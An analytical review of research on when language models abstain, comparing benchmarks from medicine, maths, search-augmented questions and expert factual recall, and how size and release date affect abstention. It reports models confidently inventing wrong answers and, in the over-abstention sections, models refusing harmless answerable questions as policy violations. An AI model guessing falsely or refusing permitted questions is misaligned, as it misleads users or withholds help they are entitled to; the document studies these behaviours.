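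No model exceeds 50% on average, as Son and colleagues emphasise, but six of the 11 models identified the flaw at least once in more than half of the problems. GLM-5 can often identify the flaw but doesn't do so reliably. It succeeded at least once on 74% of the problems, and on those problems it succeeded in about two tries out of three.

A model's skill at solving hard problems does not reliably predict how often it identifies flawed ones. GLM-5 and Qwen3-235B solved similar shares of the well-posed problems, but GLM-5 identified 49% of the flaws and Qwen3-235B identified 3%. Smaller Qwen3 models did better than the large one, and the 32-billion-parameter version found 28% of the flaws at least once in three tries. When GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort was raised from medium to high, its best-of-three score rose from 19% to 26% on the well-posed problems but fell from 61% to 53% on the flawed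 ones, a difference of eight problems.

There are two reasons to be careful with these scores. Son and colleagues don't report how often the models call a sound problem ill-posed, so a model that says this about every problem it can't solve would score well. The only judge they describe, GPT-5 Mini, compares a model's final answer with a reference answer and isn't given the question or the working. If they used the same judge for the flawed problems, it could hardly check whether a model's diagnosis was mathematically correct.

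Mathematics tasks vary widely in difficulty. Across the three maths datasets, abstention falls from over 90% to about two thirds and then to less than half, even though the later tests used stronger models. The judges and prompts also differ, but the most natural explanation is that a missing story is easier to notice than a missing assumption in a research problem.

### Medicine

Models almost never abstained on MediQ, which by that reasoning should be easy. With the patient's details removed, a question might ask for the best next step in treatment and list four drugs without saying who is ill or with what. A doctor would object to such a question immediately.

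The multiple-choice format may partly explain the near-zero abstention rate on the medical questions, since it encourages models to pick a letter and has no option for "cannot tell". But the cut science and maths exam questions in AbstentionBench are also multiple choice, and o1 abstained on 78% of the science questions and 70% of the maths questions. Some of the medical questions may also remain answerable after the cut, for example because one treatment is standard for most patients, but a great many would have to be answerable to explain a rate near zero.

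Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested what happens when the list does include a way out. They used questions from MedQA, which draws on US medical licensing exams, and from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical reasoning questions, and prepared four versions of each:

- the original question;
- the original with an option to abstain, inserted at a random position in the list;
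- the question with key details removed;
- the question with key details removed and the option to abstain.

GPT-4.1 mini chose which details to remove. Because most of the patient's story remains, the incomplete questions are closer to a real consultation than MediQ's. The abstention rate is the share of questions on which a model picks the option to abstain.

Machcha and colleagues also measured uncertainty, using a method called conformal prediction. The idea is to turn the probabilities that a model assigns to the options into a set of plausible answers. One of their two scoring rules gives option *y* on question *x* the score

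*s*(*x*, *y*) = 1 − *f*(*x*)<sub>*y*</sub>

where *f*(*x*)<sub>*y*</sub> is the probability that the model assigns to that option. They set aside 30% of the questions and found the threshold *q* that the correct answer's score stayed within about 90% of the time. For each remaining question, the set contains every option whose score is no higher than *q*.

If *q* is 0.7, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 0.3, and a larger set means more uncertainty. When a model gives four drugs probabilities of 0.45, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.05, the set contains the first two. When it gives one drug a probability of 0.9, the set contains only that drug.

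Across most models, abstention and set size rose most when the question both lacked details and offered the option to abstain. Removing details without offering the option had the smallest effect on set size. Some closed models, including GPT-4.1, didn't follow this pattern. Even highly accurate models often failed to abstain when uncertain. Machcha and colleagues conclude that offering an explicit option to abstain matters far more than removing information.

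Part of that result follows from the design. A model can't choose to abstain when that option isn't on the list, so adding it can only raise the abstention rate. It could also make the set larger, even if the model is no less sure of the medicine, because there is one more option to include. When complete and incomplete questions both offered the option, models generally abstained more on the incomplete ones, so they did respond to the missing information. However, the prompt required a single-letter reply, so the models couldn't ask the patient for the missing detail, as a doctor normally would.

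### Supplied documents and search

When an unanswerable question comes with a document, the model has to establish that the document doesn't contain the answer. One AbstentionBench question asks what the University of Chicago holds every February, and comes with a passage about the university's traditions that describes events in January, May and summer. Qwen 2.5 32B correctly replied that the passage mentions nothing in February. QASPER, another dataset in the collection, sets the same kind of task with an entire computer science paper, so the model has far more text to check.

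In DeclineCraft, Thakur and colleagues gave models the same questions with and without documents. Their search program combines keyword and meaning-based matching and returns the top five passages. On the 300 questions about newer Minecraft features, models correctly abstained an average of 17.1% of the time without documents and 56.4% after one search. Llama 3.3 70B invented a figure for copper horse armor without documents but abstained when given the passages.

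When the models could ask for more rounds of searching, average abstention fell back ten points to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. Other attempts to improve the search also lowered abstention. Retrieving ten passages instead of five had this effect, as did adding one step that rewrites the query and another that reorders the results, for all 12 models on which Thakur and colleagues tried it.

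This is probably because better searches find more text that is related to the question but doesn't answer it. That was already common with a single search. For 71% of the questions about new features, the five passages included at least one that the question writer had used for the opening scene, which by design didn't contain the missing fact. A model given several pages about horses and armor may answer because they are closely related to the question.

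Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, found that even the first search can make models less likely to abstain on questions with no answer. They built a set of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, and matched the two halves for length and wording so that models couldn't use style to distinguish them. They tested nine models without search and with up to ten searches of Wikipedia. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered abstention on all three kinds of unanswerable question.

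Much of the drop comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5% overall. None of the other eight lost more than six points, and Kimi-K2 gained slightly. The last two columns below exclude Hermes3-3B.

| Reason to abstain | Nine models, no search | Nine models, with search | Eight models, no search | Eight models, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown answer | 65.0% | 60.4% | 63.1% | 63.5% |
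| False premise | 69.6% | 60.7% | 67.8% | 64.1% |
| Missing context | 27.7% | 22.0% | 27.1% | 23.2% |

Xie and colleagues summarise the harm from search as a 12.8% fall in abstention, a relative figure that includes Hermes. For a typical model in the group, search made almost no difference on unknown answers and lowered abstention by about four points in each of the other two categories. The effect of repeated searching seems more robust. When they raised o4-mini's limit from no searches to 19, accuracy stopped improving after about seven, while abstention kept getting worse.

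One search more than triples abstention in DeclineCraft but slightly reduces it here because the questions differ in where the flaw lies. Xie and colleagues' examples include who won the 2030 World Cup, how many eggs tigers lay and what the capital of Georgia is, which could mean the country or the US state. A model can detect the problem with each of these from the question alone, and reading Wikipedia mostly adds distractions. In DeclineCraft, nothing in the question about copper horse armor shows that the model lacks the answer, but a page that lists leather, iron, gold and diamond armor does, or at least makes the gap easy to notice.

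Xie and colleagues' analysis supports this explanation, since models abstained much more when the search results contained "negative evidence", which roughly means text that counts against there being an answer. The scoring rules also contribute. Xie and colleagues follow AbstentionBench's broad definition of abstention, while Thakur and colleagues don't count premise denials. Under the lenient count, the gain from one search in DeclineCraft shrinks to about 21 points. In both studies, further searching made abstention worse.

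### Outdated facts and moral dilemmas

When a model's information is outdated, the question can be valid and the model may have learned an answer that looks correct. To abstain, it has to identify the answer as one that can change over time. Qwen 2.5 32B gave the date of its last update and suggested checking the website when asked for the current audience score of a television series. OLMo 7B named "President Hillary Clinton" when asked which sitting president had most recently lost a bid for re-election.

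The 95% for Llama 3.1 8B suggests that chat models from 2024 had largely learned to add a disclaimer, which is enough to count as abstaining. The newer models score far lower, and Gemini 3 is the lowest at 20%. But the labels date from late 2024 and newer models may know the changed answers, so low recall on this old edition of FreshQA is weak evidence of a fault in a new model. The other scores on Wizwand's page fit this explanation, since Gemini 3 was also the most accurate of the three newer models on questions that did call for an answer, at 82%, compared with 70% for GPT-5.2 and 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar pattern among older models. Those with higher accuracy on FreshQA abstained less, while on the cut school maths problems the more accurate models abstained more.

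MoralChoice describes moral situations and offers possible actions. Nearly everyone would choose the same action in some situations, but in others the choice is contested, and Kirichenko and colleagues want the model to recognise that no single answer is correct. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 73% of subjective questions, but that figure combines MoralChoice with public controversies, requests for opinions and questions that treat the model as a person who knows the user. Recall on MoralChoice alone could be quite different, particularly since its questions are multiple choice and most of the others are open-ended.

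It is also debatable whether choosing an action is a failure. A person who presents two options and asks for a recommendation may want one, and a model can recommend an action without claiming that everyone would agree. The bar for what counts as abstaining on subjective questions can also be low. Kirichenko and colleagues present Qwen 2.5 32B's reply about the most innovative living inventor as an example of appropriate abstention, though it says the choice is subjective and then names several candidates. A user might reasonably see that as a helpful answer.

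### Is it the domain or the type of flaw?

In most of these comparisons, the domain and the reason a question has no answer both change. The false-premise questions cover general knowledge, the medical questions all lack context, and the questions about outdated facts are mostly about news. If models do badly on MediQ, the cause could be the medical content or the missing context.

The datasets that Kirichenko and colleagues made by cutting text come closest to holding the flaw constant across domains, and the model and judge are also the same. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 91% of the school maths problems, 70% of the maths exam questions and 53% of the science questions. Their appendix also lists history questions, presumably cut in the same way, at 38%. These differences may not be due to the subject, because only the school problems are open-ended, and a history question may still be answerable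 from general knowledge after its source text is removed. The order also differs between models, since o1 did better on the science questions than on the maths exams.

The type of flaw doesn't predict abstention any better. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 69% of the missing-context questions in AbstentionBench. In Xie and colleagues' category of the same name, all nine models scored between 24% and 32% without search, though some were far larger than Llama 3.1 8B. The main difference is that their category draws on MediQ, questions about invented species and puzzles about simulated worlds, and has none of the maths problems with information removed, on which models do well. The judges also differ, but probably not enough to explain a 40-point gap.

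The visibility of the flaw explains more of the pattern than either label does. It fits the decline from school problems with information removed to research mathematics, and the finding that documents help with copper horse armor but not with tiger eggs. It doesn't fit MediQ, where models answer despite an obvious gap, so something about exam-style medical questions must be pushing them to answer. None of these studies ran the experiment needed to separate these influences, which would take one set of answerable questions from several subjects, add each type of flaw to every question, and present each version with and without a list of options.

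## How often models abstain when an answer exists but they do not know it

When a question is clear and complete, its wording gives no sign that a model lacks the answer, so the model can only decide whether to abstain by judging its own memory. One such question, among the examples that Jackson and colleagues give their grading model, is which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case. The correct answer is Faulkner County. The sample wrong answer is Polk County, stated without any sign of doubt.

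AA-Omniscience began with 6,000 such questions. When it launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models gave more correct answers than wrong ones. Jackson and colleagues had GPT-5 write the questions and made them hard by aiming for facts that only an expert would know. A model that gets half of them wrong should do much better on everyday questions.

### Launch results

The share of all questions that a model got wrong can be calculated from the published figures. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had a hallucination rate of 81%, which works out to wrong answers on about 49% of all questions. Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% of questions correctly and had an index of 4.8. The index is the correct share minus the wrong share, so it got about 31% of questions wrong.

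| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Index | Correct share of right-or-wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 4.8 | 54% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | just above 0 | 50% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | about −6 | 42% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | about −10 | 44% |

GPT-5 answered about 88% of the questions and Claude 4.1 Opus about 67%. Compared with Opus, GPT-5 answered only three percentage points more of the questions correctly, but 18 points more incorrectly. The gap between the models looks mostly like a difference in willingness to abstain rather than in knowledge.

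Claude 4.5 Haiku knows much less than GPT-5 and declines much more often, which gave it the lowest hallucination rate at launch, 26%. Yet of its answers graded right or wrong, about 58% were wrong, compared with 56% for GPT-5. An answer from Haiku is therefore slightly less trustworthy than one from GPT-5, even though Haiku's hallucination rate is less than a third as high. The launch announcement by Jackson and colleagues also lists Haiku's hallucination rate as 28% in one place, which would raise its share of wrong answers by about two points.

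A fairer comparison for Haiku is gpt-oss-120b, which was about as accurate but guessed much more often. Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates at launch, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.1 Opus both at 48%. These models differ in factual knowledge, so something in Anthropic's training probably makes them more likely to decline.

Some of the gap between models may come from how they interpret "do not know". The instructions tell a model to admit when it doesn't know an answer but don't explain the scoring, so a model that is 40% sure isn't told that this is too low to answer.

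The grading also lets a model guess without risk if it first says that it doesn't know the answer. In another of the grader's examples, a model is asked who first proposed a thought experiment about fake barns. It replies that it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Although Ginet is correct, the grader is told to mark the reply as not attempted.

### Differences between domains

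Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led both in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Weaker models also did well in some subjects; Grok 4 Fast, for example, ranked 16th overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

These rankings don't separate knowledge from caution. Claude 4.1 Opus could lead in law because it knows more law, or because it declines more of the questions it would get wrong. It was less accurate than GPT-5 and Grok 4 across the whole benchmark, which suggests that caution is at least part of the reason. But Jackson and colleagues report only the index for each domain, without separate accuracy or hallucination rates.

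The colour scale is also set separately for each domain, so it can't show whether models in general do worse on law than on health. Jackson and colleagues made 600 questions public, but they warn that these are too few for reliable results by domain, so other researchers can't use them to find out either.

### The leaderboard in late 2026

Gemini 3 Pro soon overtook the launch leaders with an index of 13. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, its accuracy was 14 points above Grok 4's, or about 53%. That means about 40% of its answers were wrong, and that it guessed wrongly on more than 80% of the questions it didn't get right. Gemini 3 Flash had an even higher hallucination rate of 91%, according to TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart*. Artificial Analysis listed its accuracy at 54%, which implies an index of about 12 at that hallucination rate. A model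 that almost never abstained could therefore beat every model from the launch by answering more questions correctly.

Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Fable 5 later scored 43 on the same version of the benchmark, answering 65% of the questions correctly. It answered about 22% incorrectly, the same share as Claude 4.5 Haiku. But its hallucination rate works out at 63%, compared with 26% for Haiku, because the rate counts only the questions a model did not answer correctly, which were 35% of the total for Fable 5 and 84% for Haiku.

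Very low rates can be just as misleading. On the leaderboard that Fable 5 led, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. A model that small is unlikely to know many expert facts, so it must have declined nearly every question. When Jackson and colleagues launched the benchmark, they could say that no real model behaved this way.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the questions with a new set, version 1.1, and renamed the index the Net Score. On 1 November, Gemini 4 Carbon led the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy. The full shares below are calculated from the published figures and rounded.

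| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

Fable 5.1 gave more correct answers, but Carbon scored higher because it declined to answer questions on which Fable guessed. Of the answers graded either correct or incorrect, about 93% of Carbon's were correct, compared with 76% of Fable's. Fable's entry is labeled "Default Fallback", which suggests that another model may have answered some of its questions.

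In a press report, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, Voss (2026) gives a lower rate for Carbon, 4.2%, from an update on 7 November. The leaderboard of 1 November lists Carbon at 11% and a different Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, at 4%. Voss describes the 4.2% as the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of questions correctly. Argon could meet that threshold, since its 4% rate and a score below third place allow for up to about 48% correct answers. The most likely explanation is that Voss attributed Argon's figure to Carbon, although a revision on 7 November could also account for the difference. Until Artificial Analysis' own page confirms the lower number, 11% is the better figure to use.

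Voss also wrongly presents the 4.2% as the share of factual questions on which the model hallucinates. The error happens to be small for Carbon, which got about 5% of all the questions wrong. The same error for Fable 5.1 would give 69% instead of 22%.

Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable, according to Artificial Analysis, so the difference between 4.8 and 54 doesn't measure a year's progress. To make version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions, the company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. It also changed the grading model from Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview to GPT-5.6 Luna. Most models score lower on the new version, so Carbon would probably have scored above 54 on the old questions.

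### Do some models decline too often?

AA-Omniscience can't show how many of the questions in Carbon's 37% the model could have got right. Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *KGHaluBench* that several models decline so often that they become much less useful.

Their program picks a random entry from Wikidata, a public database with roughly 118 million entries on people, albums, businesses and other subjects. It picks three facts about that entry and asks the model for an overview of about 200 words that includes them. For Robin Williams, the facts might be his occupation, his place of birth and his children. The instructions tell the model to say it cannot answer if it doesn't know the subject well enough.

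A small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, decides whether each response is an abstention. If it isn't, the program compares the response with the subject's Wikipedia description to see whether it is about the right subject, then checks the three facts. Each correct fact earns one point, and an abstention also earns one point, a third of full marks. Robertson and colleagues ran 25 models on ten sets of 150 questions and adjusted the scores for difficulty.

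| Model | Declined | Wrong subject, as a share of responses that did not decline | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 55.9% | 49.6% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 49.7% | 7.7% | 49.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.4% | 13.0% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36.9% | 10.3% | 52.7% |
| GPT-5 | 10.1% | 8.2% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0% | 14.2% | 61.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.4% | 21.6% | 48.1% |

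Robertson and colleagues single out gpt-oss-20B, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 for declining too often, but they count every declined question and don't test whether the model knew the answer. Many Wikidata entries are obscure, so declining half the questions could be reasonable.

gpt-oss-20B seems to know little about these subjects. Even when it chose to answer, half of its responses failed the check for being about the right subject. Too much caution is therefore unlikely to explain its abstentions, and it probably should have declined more of the questions it answered.

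GPT-5 Mini is a better candidate, because it rarely got the subject wrong when it did answer. Comparing it with GPT-4.1 Mini, an OpenAI model with the same training cut-off that almost never declined, gives a rough estimate of what it withheld. About 17 of GPT-5 Mini's 50 points came from abstentions and 33 from correct facts, while nearly all of GPT-4.1 Mini's 48 points came from correct facts. If the two models know the same amount, GPT-5 Mini gave up about 15 points' worth of facts by declining half of the questions.

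That comes to about 0.9 correct facts out of three for each declined question. So GPT-5 Mini probably withheld some useful information, but a typical attempt would have contained about two errors or omissions for every correct fact. Whether the model was too cautious depends on what the user would do with such an answer. The estimate is approximate because the two models may not know the same amount and the scores include the adjustment for difficulty.

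In another pair of models with about equal knowledge, the one that abstained more often gave fewer wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both described the right subject in 38.8% of their responses. Llama declined 31.2% of the questions and described the wrong subject in 30.0%, while Gemma declined 2.5% and described the wrong subject in 58.7%.

Some models decline questions at similar rates on KGHaluBench and AA-Omniscience. GPT-5 declined about 10% on KGHaluBench and at most 12% on AA-Omniscience, and Claude 4.1 Opus declined 37% and at most 33%. But gpt-oss-120b declined 39% on KGHaluBench, even though Jackson and colleagues single it out for guessing on AA-Omniscience. Models may detect an unfamiliar name more easily than a missing detail about a familiar subject.

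### Useful and unnecessary abstention

A test that includes questions with and without answers can show whether a model abstains selectively. *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents one with 1,200 questions in four zones. The questions in the first three zones come from public question sets on common sense, trivia, medicine, science and reasoning across several facts.

| Zone | Questions | Content | Example |
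|---|---|---|---|
| A | 420 | More prominent subjects | Where was the first nuclear reactor built, by Enrico Fermi? |
| B | 300 | Less prominent subjects | Whose X-ray work helped Crick and Watson find the structure of DNA? |
| C | 240 | Public questions with a distraction added | What did James drink from? (after a note that "jar" is a plausible but wrong answer) |
| D | 240 | Invented questions with no answer | Which artist created the mural "Northern Survey" for the Alderport civic hall in 2006? |

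Productive abstention, the same measure as abstention recall, is the share of Zone D questions on which a model abstains. Unnecessary abstention is the share of questions in Zones A to C on which it abstains. The main score, reliability, is the share of all questions on which the model answers correctly in Zones A to C or abstains in Zone D. Meng and colleagues tested nine open models on 1,080 of the questions, with thinking switched off in the two that offer it, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Three older models, all versions of FLAN-T5, never abstained. Results for the other six are below.

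| Model | Correct, Zones A–C | Productive abstention | Unnecessary abstention | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.3% | 92.5% | 5.7% | 57.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 44.2% | 93.9% | 3.6% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.3% | 100% | 36.0% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.7% | 80.8% | 32.9% | 38.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.4% | 11.3% | 0.1% | 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.2% | 46.5% | 12.5% | 15.7% |

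Qwen3-8B abstained on every question in Zone D, but it also abstained on more than a third of the questions that had answers. Qwen3.5-9B and Mistral Small abstained almost as often in Zone D and far less often elsewhere.

The word "unnecessary" is too strong for some of these abstentions, because the measure includes questions whose answers the model didn't know. On the 867 test questions with answers, Qwen3-8B was right 297 times, wrong 258 times and abstained 312 times, so it was right on 54% of the questions it attempted. If it would have done no better on the questions it declined, at least about 140 of its abstentions avoided a wrong answer.

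Reliability scores both an abstention and a wrong answer as zero in Zones A to C, so a model does best by always guessing, just as it does under plain accuracy. Applying the Omniscience Index formula to the same 867 questions gives Qwen3-8B, which looks overcautious by Reliability, a score of about +4, slightly ahead of Qwen3.5-9B at about +2 and further ahead of Mistral Small at about −8.

The high scores in Zone D also need caution. Meng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the wording of 120 questions, and it could tell Zone D questions from the rest almost perfectly (0.98, where 0.5 is chance). The equivalent figure for DeclineCraft was 0.57. Words such as "observatory", "composer" and "festival" distinguished Zone D questions, so models may be reacting to the style of the questions as well as to a lack of knowledge. Zone D questions also have no answers, like questions about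 invented novels, while Zones A to C are closer to the ordinary case of a fact that the model never learned.

The results also depend on the prompt. The standard prompt tells models to abstain "only when" the answer is unknown or can't be determined, while a shorter one asks them to answer or explicitly abstain. Switching to the shorter prompt raised Llama 3 8B's productive abstention from 11% to 73% and lowered its accuracy on questions with answers from 41% to 37%. Llama's abstention rate under a single prompt is therefore a poor measure of what it knows.

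The most direct way to find over-abstention is to ask the same questions again with a prompt that asks for a best guess and doesn't offer abstention as an option. Meng and colleagues did this with three models. Qwen2.5-1.5B gave only 71 correct answers under the standard prompt, mainly because it labelled two thirds of its responses as policy refusals, even on harmless questions. Its score under the guessing prompt corresponds to about 253 correct answers.

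So it had withheld at least 180 answers that it could give when prompted to guess. Some of those will have been lucky guesses, since part of the test is multiple choice, and such a small model may have had trouble with the four-line reply format in the standard prompt. Llama 3 8B had hardly ever abstained on these questions, and its correct answers fell from 359 to about 305 with the guessing prompt.

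## Whether larger and newer models abstain better

A larger model usually knows more than a smaller one, so there are fewer questions it should decline. Many people would also expect it to be better at recognising those questions. By analogy, an experienced lawyer can usually tell which cases they have never read, while a first-year student is much less able to.

Some evidence suggests that larger models can better estimate whether their answers are correct. Kirichenko and colleagues cite earlier work by Kadavath and colleagues, who asked models for the probability that an answer was correct. With the right prompt, these probabilities became better calibrated as models grew, meaning that answers given a 70% chance were right closer to 70% of the time. But a well-calibrated model doesn't necessarily abstain well, because it may still give an answer that it thinks has only a 30% chance of being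 right.

### Does knowing more help a model recognise its limits?

Whether larger and newer models abstain better depends on why the question calls for abstention. A model needs to know who wrote *Tom Sawyer* to reject the question about when George Orwell wrote it, so extra knowledge helps directly. It only needs to know that the dose depends on weight to ask for the dog's weight, and small models presumably know that too. When a question is sound and the model lacks the fact, extra knowledge might even make abstention less likely.

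For an experiment in *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) wrote 350 short questions about real but obscure artworks and research papers and about invented ones, using the same question templates for both. For example, "Surface 6" by Abir Karmakar is a real artwork, while "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" by Aisha K. Belmonte doesn't exist. Models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and had more trouble with the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title leaves no consistent trace in the training data, whereas an obscure one often leaves some, so a guess based on those traces has a chance of being right.

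If that is correct, a larger model could guess more often because it has learned a little about more subjects. Fan and colleagues don't compare model sizes when they discuss this experiment, so this is only a possibility. But it shows that a model can have more knowledge without being better at identifying the questions it can't answer.

On AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5 gave fewer wrong answers than the much older Claude 4.1 Opus, even though it was more likely to guess when it didn't have the right answer. A lower error rate alone therefore doesn't show that a model has become better at abstaining.

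### Llama at three sizes

Kirichenko and colleagues ran the most direct test of the effect of size. They compared Llama 3.1 8B, 70B and 405B, plus Llama 3.3 70B, on abstention recall averaged over all the datasets in AbstentionBench. The averages hardly differed despite an about 50-fold range in parameter count. The comparison is fairly clean because all the models come from one developer's family, so differences between developers' training methods can't hide the effect of size.

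Results look similar across developers. GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to rank highly, but Llama 3.1 8B wasn't far behind. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B were the two best models on average.

The average could be flat because size has opposite effects on different kinds of question, which cancel out. The more accurate models abstained more on the cut school maths problems but less on FreshQA, and both results make sense. A model that is good at maths can more easily notice that it has nothing to calculate with. On questions about current events, a model that recalls facts well is more likely to have an answer, and an outdated answer looks as good to it as a current one.

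Some datasets, such as BIG-Bench Known Unknowns and MediQ, also leave little room for size to matter because nearly all models do very well or very badly on them. Including these datasets shrinks any difference in the average. So the Llama comparison is good evidence that making a model bigger doesn't improve abstention in general, but weaker evidence that size makes no difference to any particular kind of abstention.

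### Size and release date in DeclineCraft

Thakur and colleagues tested a wider range of models, including many from 2025 and 2026, on their Minecraft questions. They used Spearman's *ρ*, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical). The *p*-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real association. Each model counts once, using its result after a single search, with thinking turned on if users can switch it on or off.

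The last column gives an approximate 95% interval for each correlation. A standard way to calculate it is to take artanh(*ρ*) ± 1.96 / √(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of models, and apply tanh to both ends.

| Quantities compared | Models | *ρ* | *p* | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters and correct abstention | 20 | −0.24 | 0.31 | −0.62 to +0.23 |
| Active parameters and correct abstention | 20 | +0.21 | 0.37 | −0.26 to +0.60 |
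| Release month and correct abstention | 27 | −0.16 | 0.42 | −0.51 to +0.23 |
| Total parameters and accuracy | 20 | +0.60 | 0.005 | +0.21 to +0.82 |

A model's active parameters are the ones it uses for each token. In many recent models these are only a fraction of the total, so ranking models by active parameters can give a quite different order from ranking them by total parameters.

None of the three correlations with abstention is statistically significant, but size and age may still have an effect. With 20 models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.44 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, so this test would miss most moderate effects. The interval for total parameters ranges from a fairly strong tendency for larger models to abstain less to a weak tendency for them to abstain more. The interval for active parameters includes a benefit as strong as the one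 for accuracy.

Across the same 20 models, those with more total parameters clearly tend to answer more questions correctly, and the interval for that correlation barely overlaps the one for abstention. Total size probably has much less effect, if any, on abstention than on accuracy.

Comparing related models shows why the overall correlations are weak. The figures below are also for a single search, but with thinking turned off in the models that allow this. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of its models, but nano is the smaller version in each pair.

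| Comparison | Correct abstention | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, from 4B to 27B | 57% → 71% | 54% → 65% |
| Qwen3, from 4B to 235B | 51% → 52% | 60% → 68% |
| GPT-5, from nano to mini | 59% → 70% | 71% → 74% |
| GPT-4.1, from nano to mini | 60% → 33% | 61% → 73% |
| Gemma 3 27B to the newer Gemma 4 31B | 71% → 83% | 65% → 70% |
| Qwen3 32B to the newer Qwen3.5 27B | 52% → 36% | 66% → 77% |

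Accuracy rises in every row, but abstention rises in some, stays the same in one and falls sharply in others. The larger GPT-4.1 model abstains about half as often as the smaller one, while the larger GPT-5 model abstains more often. The effect of size varies so much between families that it is hard to say anything useful about it without naming the family.

Gemma 4 31B's score of 83% could be somewhat inflated, because Thakur and colleagues used the same model to check that the old wiki pages didn't answer the questions about new features. A model may well be more likely to abstain on questions it has already judged unanswerable from the documents.

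Only the correlation with release month turns positive under the lenient rule, which counts denials as abstentions. Newer models withhold answers more often by that measure, but they are no more likely to admit that they lack the information.

Thakur and colleagues also checked whether more accurate models abstain better, using all 40 combinations of model and thinking setting. The correlation was −0.28 (*p* = 0.08), which is weak evidence that more accurate models abstain less. However, their accuracy score counts an abstention on an answerable question as zero, so caution itself lowers a model's accuracy. When they measured accuracy only on the questions a model attempted, the correlation nearly disappeared (−0.07). Adjusting the original correlation for release month made it slightly stronger and statistically significant (−0.33, *p* = 0.04), but that *p*-value is probably too low because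 many models appear twice among the 40.

### General ability

A model's size is only a rough guide to its ability, since a small recent model can outperform a large old one. Jackson and colleagues therefore compared scores on AA-Omniscience with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time combined ten tests of reasoning, coding, science and other skills. They conclude that general ability doesn't reliably predict broad factual knowledge or a low hallucination rate.

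MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the Intelligence Index but poorly on the Omniscience Index because they guessed so often. Llama 3.1 405B was more than a year old and well behind the best models on general tasks, yet it scored higher on the Omniscience Index than Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 Fast. Jackson and colleagues group it with Claude 4.5 Haiku among the models with less knowledge but more reliability, so much of its good score comes from caution.

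These examples show that a capable model can be bad at abstaining, but not how common that is. Jackson and colleagues plot the two indexes against each other without reporting a correlation. Differences in training could also explain part of the gap, because Llama 3.1 405B is a chat model, while Kimi K2 Thinking and gpt-oss-120b are reasoning models. And since Llama 3.1 405B is a very large model, its result is not evidence that larger models abstain worse.

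### Larger models do hallucinate less

The strongest contrary evidence comes from the main HalluHard benchmark, on which Fan and colleagues found that larger and newer models did much better. Its 950 opening questions cover law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model asks a follow-up question after each of the model's first two replies, so a conversation has three rounds. The prompts include an instruction to support factual claims with citations.

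For the first three subjects, an automated judge searches for each cited source and reads it in full where possible. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist, if its details are wrong, or if it doesn't fully support the claim. The rate is

hallucination rate = hallucinated claims / claims that the judge could extract and verify

For programming, the rate is the share of responses that contain at least one invented package, installation command or function. The average in the table weights the four subjects equally. None of these models could search the web, and Fan and colleagues turned thinking off or set it to the minimum in the OpenAI models.

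| Model | Average | Programming | Medicine | Research | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1% | 71.0% | 95.3% | 96.9% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.9% | 54.7% | 92.7% | 92.6% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 50.3% | 92.8% | 91.1% | 52.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8% | 36.8% | 72.7% | 79.4% | 46.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5% | 62.5% | 95.7% | 92.9% | 67.1% |
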